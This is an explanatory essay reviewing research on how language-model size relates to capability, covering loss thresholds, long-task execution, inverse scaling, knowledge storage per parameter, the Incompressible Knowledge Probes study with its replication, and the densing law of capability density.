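Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that larger models did not score higher than smaller ones with the same loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks at many points during training. On some benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, all the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, then began to improve. A small model could also reach this threshold, but needed more text.

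*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found instead that among models with the same loss, the larger ones did better on other tasks after further training. Models that had kept training after their loss stopped falling also did better. The models learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, using simplified data such as sentences generated from an artificial grammar. On data this simple, models of several sizes could get close to the lowest possible loss.

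The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues studied models whose loss could hardly fall any further, so any improvement had to come from something else. Language models trained on real text are usually far from this point, so Du and colleagues' experiments are much closer to ordinary practice. Those experiments suggest that, in a given training setup, size matters mainly because it lowers the loss. But they covered only three sizes from one developer, so they can't rule out smaller differences, especially between facts and skills.

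K2-Horizon provides some evidence that loss tracks benchmark scores, and one exception. During pretraining, the 36-billion-parameter model's loss stayed slightly above the 32-billion-parameter dense model's. Its scores on four benchmarks were also lower, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. But at one point in the later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 28 points and its GSM8K score by about 15, without a corresponding jump in loss. Both scores recovered by the next test. Loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide a failure that affects only a few important ones, such as those in the final answer.

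The step from loss to ability is also the weakest part of the theory of scaling. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often merge. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as training computation increases. Researchers can test this, but few people would be interested in it if loss had no connection with ability. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no observation could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

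The choice of measure may create some of the sudden jumps in scores. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability 0.8, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. This rises to about 35% at a probability of 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Gradual progress on single digits can therefore appear as a leap on a test that gives credit only for complete answers. Schaeffer and others (2023) found that apparent leaps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when the score gave partial credit.

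### Small gains over long tasks

The same arithmetic suggests why size might matter more for long tasks than for short questions. If a model completes each step correctly with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

$H$ is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, this improvement would raise the score by less than one point, and it might look as if progress was ending.

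Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They wanted to measure execution alone, so they designed a task that required no planning and no stored facts. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn, the researchers named one or more of these words, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total.

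One study compared sizes within two families, Qwen3 (4 billion to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion to 27 billion). All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the running total correct for many more turns. Even the largest Qwen3 model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models were given all the information they needed, so the larger ones did better because of skill rather than knowledge of more facts. A single-turn test would have missed almost all of this advantage.

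The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't make later mistakes more likely, but the experiment showed that it does. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model went wrong on the next turn, even though that turn was no harder. Using a larger model did not fix this. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did not have the problem, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. More parameters helped models carry out long tasks, but training them to reason before answering helped more.

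The task is artificial, and agents on real jobs can often notice a mistake and undo it. Still, it may explain why the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models were level on short programming problems but 18 points apart on long command-line tasks.

### When larger models did worse

For a few years, researchers also looked for tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) described 11 such tasks found through a public contest. One task asked models to write a well-known saying with a different last word. Larger models had memorised the saying more firmly, so they more often gave the usual ending instead.

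Most of these trends did not last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on the same 11 tasks. Performance on six tasks fell at first and then rose again in the largest model. Only four still got steadily worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a tempting wrong task alongside the right one. A medium-sized model can do the wrong task, while a larger one can recognise that it should ignore it. Inverse scaling now has little bearing on whether to expect more from a larger model, but it showed that a trend across a few small sizes can reverse.

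### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker argues more broadly against relying on size in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Her evidence, as Dubach summarises it in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), includes two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, during which compact models increasingly beat much larger predecessors. Llama-3-8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that attempts to predict performance on tasks have had unclear or inconsistent results.

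These examples show that a larger model is not always more capable, but they are much weaker evidence about models of the same date. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, and BLOOM had only about two training tokens per parameter, as was usual at the time. The leaderboard may also make small models look better than they are, because they are much cheaper to adapt and submit, so the best small entry probably came from a larger pool of attempts.

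Falcon 180B scored lower than Llama-3-8B, although it had far more parameters and was only seven months older. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about five times as many operations as training Llama-3-8B. Differences in data quality and training method must explain the result, and Chinchilla's formula includes neither.

The best reply to Hooker is a paper that sets out to measure these differences between developers, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models instead of training their own. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the most important, a kind of general capability, accounted for about 80% by itself.

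Within each family, this general capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Some families turned computation into capability more efficiently than others, so a model from an inefficient family can score lower than a much smaller one from an efficient family, as Falcon did, even though size remains a good guide within both. Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, including on some tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found predictions of this kind missing from the strong scaling hypothesis.

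A successor, *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), includes parameters and training tokens separately instead of combining them into a single measure of computation, which makes it more relevant to the question of size. It assumes that a few shared skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, underlie the benchmark scores, and that all model families follow the same pattern apart from their efficiency.

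Much of Hooker's argument holds even if this reply is correct. Predicting a model's score from its size requires knowing how efficient its family is, and the only way to learn that is to test at least one member. The parameter count of a new developer's first model doesn't show how efficient its family is.

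## Does a larger model know more facts?

Size should matter most for factual recall. A founding year that can't be inferred from other facts takes about 9 bits to store, and better training can't remove the need to store them. The two Inkling models fit this expectation, since the smaller one matched the larger one on reasoning but recalled fewer facts. Researchers have measured how many bits a parameter can store, and a 2026 study by Bojie Li estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall.

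### Measuring storage with invented people

Nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary model's training text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these details out in English sentences and drew each one independently, so a model couldn't infer one from another. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns, there are about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, so specifying one person's details takes 47.6 bits.

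A model may know some details only partly. To count what it has stored, the researchers measured its loss on the words that carry facts and ignored the filler around them. If the loss on one person's details is 10 bits, the model has stored the other 37.6. They counted names in a similar way, because the model also has to learn which of the possible names are real. With $M$ people, $K$ possible names and $N$ parameters,

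$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{M(\log_2 K - \ell_{\text{name}}) + M(47.6 - \ell_{\text{details}})}{N},$$

where each $\ell$ is the average remaining loss in bits. A model that has perfectly learned a million people, with 160 million possible names, has stored about 55 million bits, of which 7.3 bits per person are for the name.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words. The best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever their width or depth, and none stored more than 2.3. Designs like those of Llama and Mistral stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as did models without any feed-forward steps, so attention matrices can store facts too. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer the same questions about the other half, which shows that they could use the facts they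 had stored.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which a model can only memorise. If each token is one of 1,024 possibilities, a string of 50 tokens contains 500 bits. A model whose predictions can encode that string in 100 bits has memorised the other 400. They trained each model on larger and larger sets until the total memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. The average across the GPT-style models they tested was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average by only about a tenth, so most of the extra precision went unused.

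The same researchers found that models trained on real text memorised individual samples until they reached their capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each sample and began to learn general patterns.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) includes a third measurement, in which small transformers had to memorize a random partner between 1 and 512 for each pair of numbers. Each partner takes 9 bits to specify, the same as a founding year. The transformers learned 80% of the associations and stored 2.9 bits per parameter.

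### How many founding years fit in 8 billion parameters?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, enough for about 1.8 billion founding years at 9 bits each. This estimate depends heavily on the experiment that produced the figure of 2 bits per parameter.

| Setting | Bits per parameter | Founding years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.6 |
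| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.9 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.8 |
| Random nine-bit associations | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.2 |

These totals assume that the model stores nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they put at less than 14 billion bits.

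Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the amount of knowledge the models stored, but rounding to 4 bits removed more than half of it. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for any token. Counting all parameters, a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter, so parameters that are inactive for most tokens evidently store facts nearly as well as those that are always active.

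The training text mattered much more. In one experiment, one-eighth of the text consisted of useful biographies, and the rest described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without this junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a marker, comparable to a web address, to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

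### Why recall rises with the logarithm of size

Ordinary training text mentions a few facts millions of times and most facts hardly ever. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and that this relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models of that time would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in their training text.

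A simple model shows how rare facts produce a logarithm. Suppose the fact at popularity rank $r$ appears in proportion to $1/r$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The tenth most popular fact then appears a tenth as often as the first. Suppose also that a model retains the $F$ most popular facts out of $T$, and that $F$ is proportional to its parameter count. The share of all mentions that concern facts it knows is

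$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{F}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}} \approx \frac{\ln F}{\ln T}.$$

If there are 10 billion facts, a model that retains a million of them covers about 60% of mentions. A model ten times larger retains 10 million and covers 70%, and a model a hundred times larger than the first covers 80%. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the number of facts retained by ten but raises coverage by only ten percentage points.

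This result depends on the choice of questions. It holds if facts appear in the test in proportion to how often they appear in the text, or if the test has the same number of questions from each tenfold band of popularity. On questions drawn evenly from all 10 billion facts, the same three models would score 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, so accuracy would be proportional to size. Test accuracy can therefore rise logarithmically with size even if the number of facts a model stores is proportional to its parameter count.

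### Fourteen hundred questions

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI (not the Li who co-wrote with Allen-Zhu), built a test around this idea. The current version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, revised in response to criticism of the first, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. About 400 came from GPT-5, and most of those are easy. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask about computer scientists. The rest are mostly handwritten.

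Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing capability. The first five have 0.5 billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion, 235 billion and about a trillion parameters. The sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and the 7.6-billion one does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, a tier 5 question asks what year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a tier 7 question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, since these are often ambiguous.

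Another language model marks the answers. Answers to the questions about researchers must include evidence, such as the title of a paper, because a model could otherwise guess a likely field. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. In the revision, wrong answers and refusals both count as zero.

Li tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The fitted line is

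$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N,$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. It predicts 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 54% for one with 80 billion and 70% for one with 800 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about 16 points. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. That is probably higher than it would be for all open-weight models, since Li left out some that refused too often or that post-training had damaged.

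A comparison within one model family gives a similar slope. Llama-3-8B scored 43.8% and Llama-3-70B scored 57.0%, a gain of 14 points per tenfold increase in size. Both models knew nearly everything in the first two tiers. The larger model's advantage was in the harder tiers, where it scored 72% against 36% in tier 4 and 32% against 12% in tier 5.

The test's design partly determines the slope. Each of the seven tiers is worth 14.3 points. Given how Li assigned questions to tiers, the smallest landmark should get about one tier right and the trillion-parameter landmark about five. That is a gain of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16 that Li measured. The measured slope is therefore not a general law about knowledge. But the design did not guarantee that dozens of other models would fall so close to the same line.

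Reasoning step by step before answering raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, and it didn't help in the hardest tier. This would make sense if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

The results also support the popularity explanation. Across 78 questions about entities with known Wikipedia traffic, page views (on a log scale) had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Learning a fact also seems to require mentions of that particular fact. For the most prominent entities, models got names right 73% of the time but founding years only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge's name appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened.

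### Total parameters, and no clear gain over time

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This agrees with the results on invented biographies, where a mixture-of-experts model stored facts nearly as well as a dense model did, even though it used only some of its parameters at a time.

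Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, or 0.13 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero. By one much-discussed estimate, the capability that developers fit into each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed that trend, accuracy would rise by about

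$$\frac{0.149 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.0129$$

a month, where 0.149 is the gain per tenfold increase in size for these 100 models. That would be 15 points a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of half a point a year to a gain of 4 points, so the results clearly rule it out.

These results don't rule out a smaller improvement. The central estimate adds up to about 4 points over the 32 months, the same gain as having 1.9 times as many parameters. The top of the interval corresponds to about 5 times as many. Doubling every 3.5 months would have been equivalent to having about 600 times as many.

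Scores on benchmarks that test reasoning follow a very different pattern. Li collected developers' published scores on SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, and on three benchmarks that mix knowledge with reasoning.

| Benchmark | Models | $R^2$ with size | $R^2$ of Li's test, same models | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
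| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Over a year, models of a given size gained about 24 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but almost nothing on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. The more a benchmark depends on reasoning, the less accurately size predicts a model's score, and the faster scores rise at a fixed size. This is the best evidence so far that size predicts factual knowledge better than reasoning skill.

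The comparison somewhat favours Li's test, because Li ran it on every model in the same way and chose questions that separate large models from small ones, while developers ran the other benchmarks under their own conditions. Neither advantage explains why the monthly gains differ so much between SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, since developers reported the scores for both, but SimpleQA's row is based on only ten models.

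### A replication

The first version of the study attracted attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is secret, had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed often could have a negative score in a tier. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This floor mainly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know the answer. Removing it lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models with over 500 billion.

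Raising the small models' scores flattens the fitted line, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size. Ten extra points multiplied a model's estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it. The best closed models score above nearly all the open-weight ones, so their size estimates depend on extending the line and are especially sensitive to its slope.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. Several highly cited scientists can share a name. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Another listed the computer scientist Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, so a model that answered "databases", the subject of his most-cited work, got no credit.

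With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The margin of error grew from a factor of 3 in either direction to a factor of 5.7, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 trillion to over 8 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan take the drop as evidence that the method can't yet give reliable figures for closed models, and they don't endorse 1.5 trillion as the real size.

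The findings about open-weight models held up much better in the replication. Accuracy still rose with the logarithm of size, and total parameter count still predicted accuracy better than active parameter count. No check showed a clear gain over time, including those that used separate baselines for each developer and each model family.

Sturgeon and Chan qualify two of these findings. They argue that the gap in $R^2$ between total and active parameters exaggerates the difference, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers $R^2$. They note that in Li's own paper, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters. They also object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the trend in capability per parameter. In their view, Li showed that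 the trend doesn't apply to rare facts, which its discoverers never meant it to cover.

### Estimating the size of closed models

Li accepted the criticism and removed the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also leaves out 89 questions that an automated check flagged as ambiguous or wrong, and it gives ranges as well as single figures.

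| Model | Estimate (trillions of parameters) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 0.9–9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 0.7 | 0.2–2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.07–0.75 |

The ranges for the first five models overlap, so the table can't establish their order. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main ranking because Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to help define the tiers, which inflates its score. Estimates based on a model's speed and price are also uncertain, by a factor of two or more.

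The scoring rule still matters a great deal. Li recalculated the estimate for GPT-5.5 under several rules:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | $R^2$ | GPT-5.5 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cannot occur | 0.91 | 4.7 |
| 1 point | replaced by zero | 0.93 | 4.9 |
| 1 point | kept | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | kept | 0.72 | 1.0 |

The scoring rules that fit the open-weight models best give the larger estimates, which is some reason to prefer Li's revised figure to the replication's. This evidence is limited because only two of the sizes used to fit the line reach a trillion parameters (about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion), and a rule that fits smaller models well can still be wrong for larger ones. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a useful test, but it came out too late for the study. The second row uses the same scoring rule that produced 9.7 trillion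 in the first version, so something besides scoring must have halved the estimate. Li reports that leaving out the flagged questions moved estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

Refusals distort the results further. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the successor was more than 20 times smaller. According to Li, the newer model probably knew many of the answers but had learned to avoid uncertain claims. The test can't confirm this, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the fact.

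Estimates of a model's size based on the facts it can recall depend on whether wrong answers are penalised. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7 run without reasoning. With a one-point penalty, the estimate for both is 1.2 trillion parameters. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses when it can't recall the answer, while Claude Opus 4.7 often declines to answer, so the comparison mostly reflects how each company trained its model to respond in such cases.

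Estimates of a model's size from its score can be very inaccurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its score implies 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score without reasoning implies 1.5 trillion, so the scores without reasoning wrongly suggest that Flash is the larger model. The estimates are usually closer than this. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2.

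Li describes factual recall as setting a lower bound on a model's size. Taken strictly, that bound is only about 800 parameters of 16 bits each, enough to store the 12,600 bits in answers to 1,400 questions at 9 bits each. The estimates in the trillions of parameters assume that a closed model's answers reflect its total knowledge in the same way that an open-weight model's do. Differences in training data and refusals can make that assumption false.

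### Are facts really incompressible?

"Incompressible" accurately describes the bits in a set of independent facts, but the minimum number of parameters needed to store them depends on how many bits a parameter can hold. The figures of 2 to 3.6 bits are measurements, not proven limits. The only firm limit is the precision of the stored numbers. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so 8 billion of them can't hold more than about 14 billion founding years, which is eight times as many as the measured 2 bits per parameter would allow.

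Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because the researchers trained their models too briefly and did too little tuning. They cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that the number of parameters with which a transformer can memorise a set of facts is close to the square root of the number of facts. By that rule, about a thousand parameters could hold a million random yes-or-no answers. But each parameter would have to carry about a thousand bits, so the theorem can't apply to models with 16-bit parameters.

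The researchers' own experiments used random facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". For each of 11 datasets, with 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. They tried many training settings and trained the models on each fact up to 40,000 times. The width required grew with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters in the attention and feed-forward steps therefore grew as the square of that logarithm, far more slowly than the number of facts.

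Despite this result, a model's total number of parameters must still keep pace with the information it stores, because each parameter has limited precision. Basareh and colleagues counted the embedding table separately. The table has a row for every subject, relation and object, so it grew with the dataset and could store much of the information itself. The models were also tiny compared with commercial ones. The experiment does cast doubt on the idea that 2 bits per parameter is a universal constant, because how much a model can store depends on where its parameters are and how carefully its developers train it.

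Real facts are also less independent than random ones. In further experiments, the same researchers used facts with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions. If one country borders another, the reverse is also true, and a model that has learned this needs to store only one of the two facts. The models used such patterns and could memorise more as a result. Li tried to exclude facts that a model could derive, so the test is weak evidence of how far better training could compress ordinary knowledge.

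The flat trend could also have causes other than limited storage. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right that 7 billion parameters are enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks, a model with a trillion has far more room than it needs for them. Yet Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, answered only 21% of Li's tier 6 questions correctly, even though most of them concern entities listed in Wikidata. Its parameters may store other information instead, or its training text may have mentioned these facts too rarely. In either case, a developer could probably have taught it many more of these facts without making it larger.

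Models of nearly the same size can differ a great deal in how many facts they know. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, among models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B scored 34.0% and Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 45.9%. On Li's line, that gap corresponds to a 5.6-fold difference in size. Refusals may explain some of the gap, and the choice of training text may well explain much of the rest. The experiment with junk biographies showed that the mixture of text alone can make a 20-fold difference in how much useful knowledge a model stores.

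Recall per parameter may have stayed flat because developers had little reason to raise it. Over the same period they worked hard on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, where better training brought large gains at a fixed size. The founding dates of obscure towns matter much less to most customers, and a model with a search tool can look them up. The flat trend among existing models doesn't rule out that a small model trained on rare facts, with many exposures and the reliable sources marked, could score far above Li's line.

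## How fast is capability per parameter rising?

At a fixed size, open-weight models have hardly improved at recalling rare facts, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found, but their scores on tests of reasoning have climbed quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned this climb into a growth rate. They defined a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N(S)}{N},$$

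where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat N(S)$ is its effective parameter size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score $S$. A model with 9 billion parameters that scores as well as a 27-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

A simpler measure would be the score divided by the number of parameters, but the smallest model nearly always ranks first on that measure, because scores rise much more slowly than size. The K2-Horizon model with 0.9 billion parameters gets 49 MMLU points per billion parameters, while the far more capable 32-billion-parameter version gets fewer than 3. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, has an index that divides scores by active parameters and by price. The index roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026, but the model that ranks first per active parameter does so because of a single benchmark. Effective parameter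 size avoids the bias toward small models by comparing one size with another.

### Turning a score into a size

Xiao and colleagues calculate density in four steps:

1. They train reference models of six sizes, from 5.2 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fit a formula for loss, $L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. This loss covers only the answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o.
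2. They fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that predicts the benchmark score from the loss: $S = c/(1 + e^{-\gamma(L-l)}) + d$. Most of the reference models do no better than random guessing, so this step uses stronger models from the MiniCPM-3 series.
3. For the model they want to measure, they run both curves backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size of a reference model trained on $D_0$ = 1 trillion tokens:

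$$\hat N = \left(\frac{L - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

4. They divide this effective size by the model's actual size.

The choice of 1 trillion tokens matters because the formula calculates loss from both model size and the amount of training text. The same loss can therefore correspond to different model sizes, depending on the amount of text.

### A doubling every three and a half months

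The researchers applied this method to 29 open models that had not been post-trained. They tested the models on MMLU, MATH, BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems), and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

They then took the highest density at each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

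$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B.$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubled every 95 days. The paper's headline doubling time of 3.3 months corresponds to rounding $A$ to 0.007.

A later version of the Densing Law paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and finds that capability density doubles every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density rises about 11-fold a year. The 22 models added since the earlier version barely changed the doubling time.

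For example, MiniCPM-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, performed about as well as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with roughly 35% of the parameters. The fitted line predicts that matching a model's performance four months later takes about 40% of its parameters.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 on 15 trillion that were more carefully cleaned. More text and better text have different implications, because a developer can raise a small model's density just by training it for longer, without discovering anything new.

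### How much comes from more text?

The Chinchilla formula estimates the effect of longer training alone, because its constants describe one fixed way of building and training models. The table shows how large a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have to be to reach the same loss as a model like Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The irreducible loss $E$ is the same for both models, so it cancels out.

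| Constants | Reducible loss of the 8-billion model | Data term at 1 trillion tokens | Left for the size term | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.259 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 82 billion | 10 |
| Refitted | 0.205 | 0.085 | 0.120 | 23 billion | 3 |

So the model has a density of about 10 with the published constants, or 3 with the refitted ones, without a better algorithm or better data. At the trend rate of doubling every 3.5 months, a density of 10 would represent about a year of progress, and a density of 3 about half a year.

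Training the small model takes about 1.5 times as many operations as training its 82-billion-parameter equivalent, and about 5 times as many as training the 23-billion-parameter one. Sturgeon and Chan, who replicated Li's study of factual recall, object to the densing law on these grounds. They ask why it is based on parameters instead of computation, and whether the trend could simply come from using more and more computation to train small models.

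The calculation also conflicts with a hypothesis behind the measure. According to Tsinghua University, the team assumed that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them in the same way. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens a density of over 20, compared with 3 for the 8-billion model. Its density is undefined under the published constants, because even an infinitely large model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have a higher loss. A benchmark of 1 trillion tokens made sense when Llama-1 was new, but it becomes less suitable as developers train on more text.

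Chinchilla's formula is only a substitute for the researchers' own fit, which has different constants and predicts a different kind of loss. In their results, Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models of its time, did not have the highest density. They explain that developers rarely have the resources to fully optimise the training of such large models.

### How much comes from better text?

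Longer training can't explain all of the rise in capability per parameter. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, described in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), has 3.8 billion parameters and scored 69% on MMLU. Llama-1 65B, with 17 times as many parameters, had scored about 63% 14 months earlier.

Phi-3-mini trained on more text, 3.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion, but by Chinchilla's formula the extra text helps only as much as multiplying the number of parameters by 1.3 to 1.6. Something else must account for the remaining factor of 10 or more. Microsoft credits the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text (text written by other language models).

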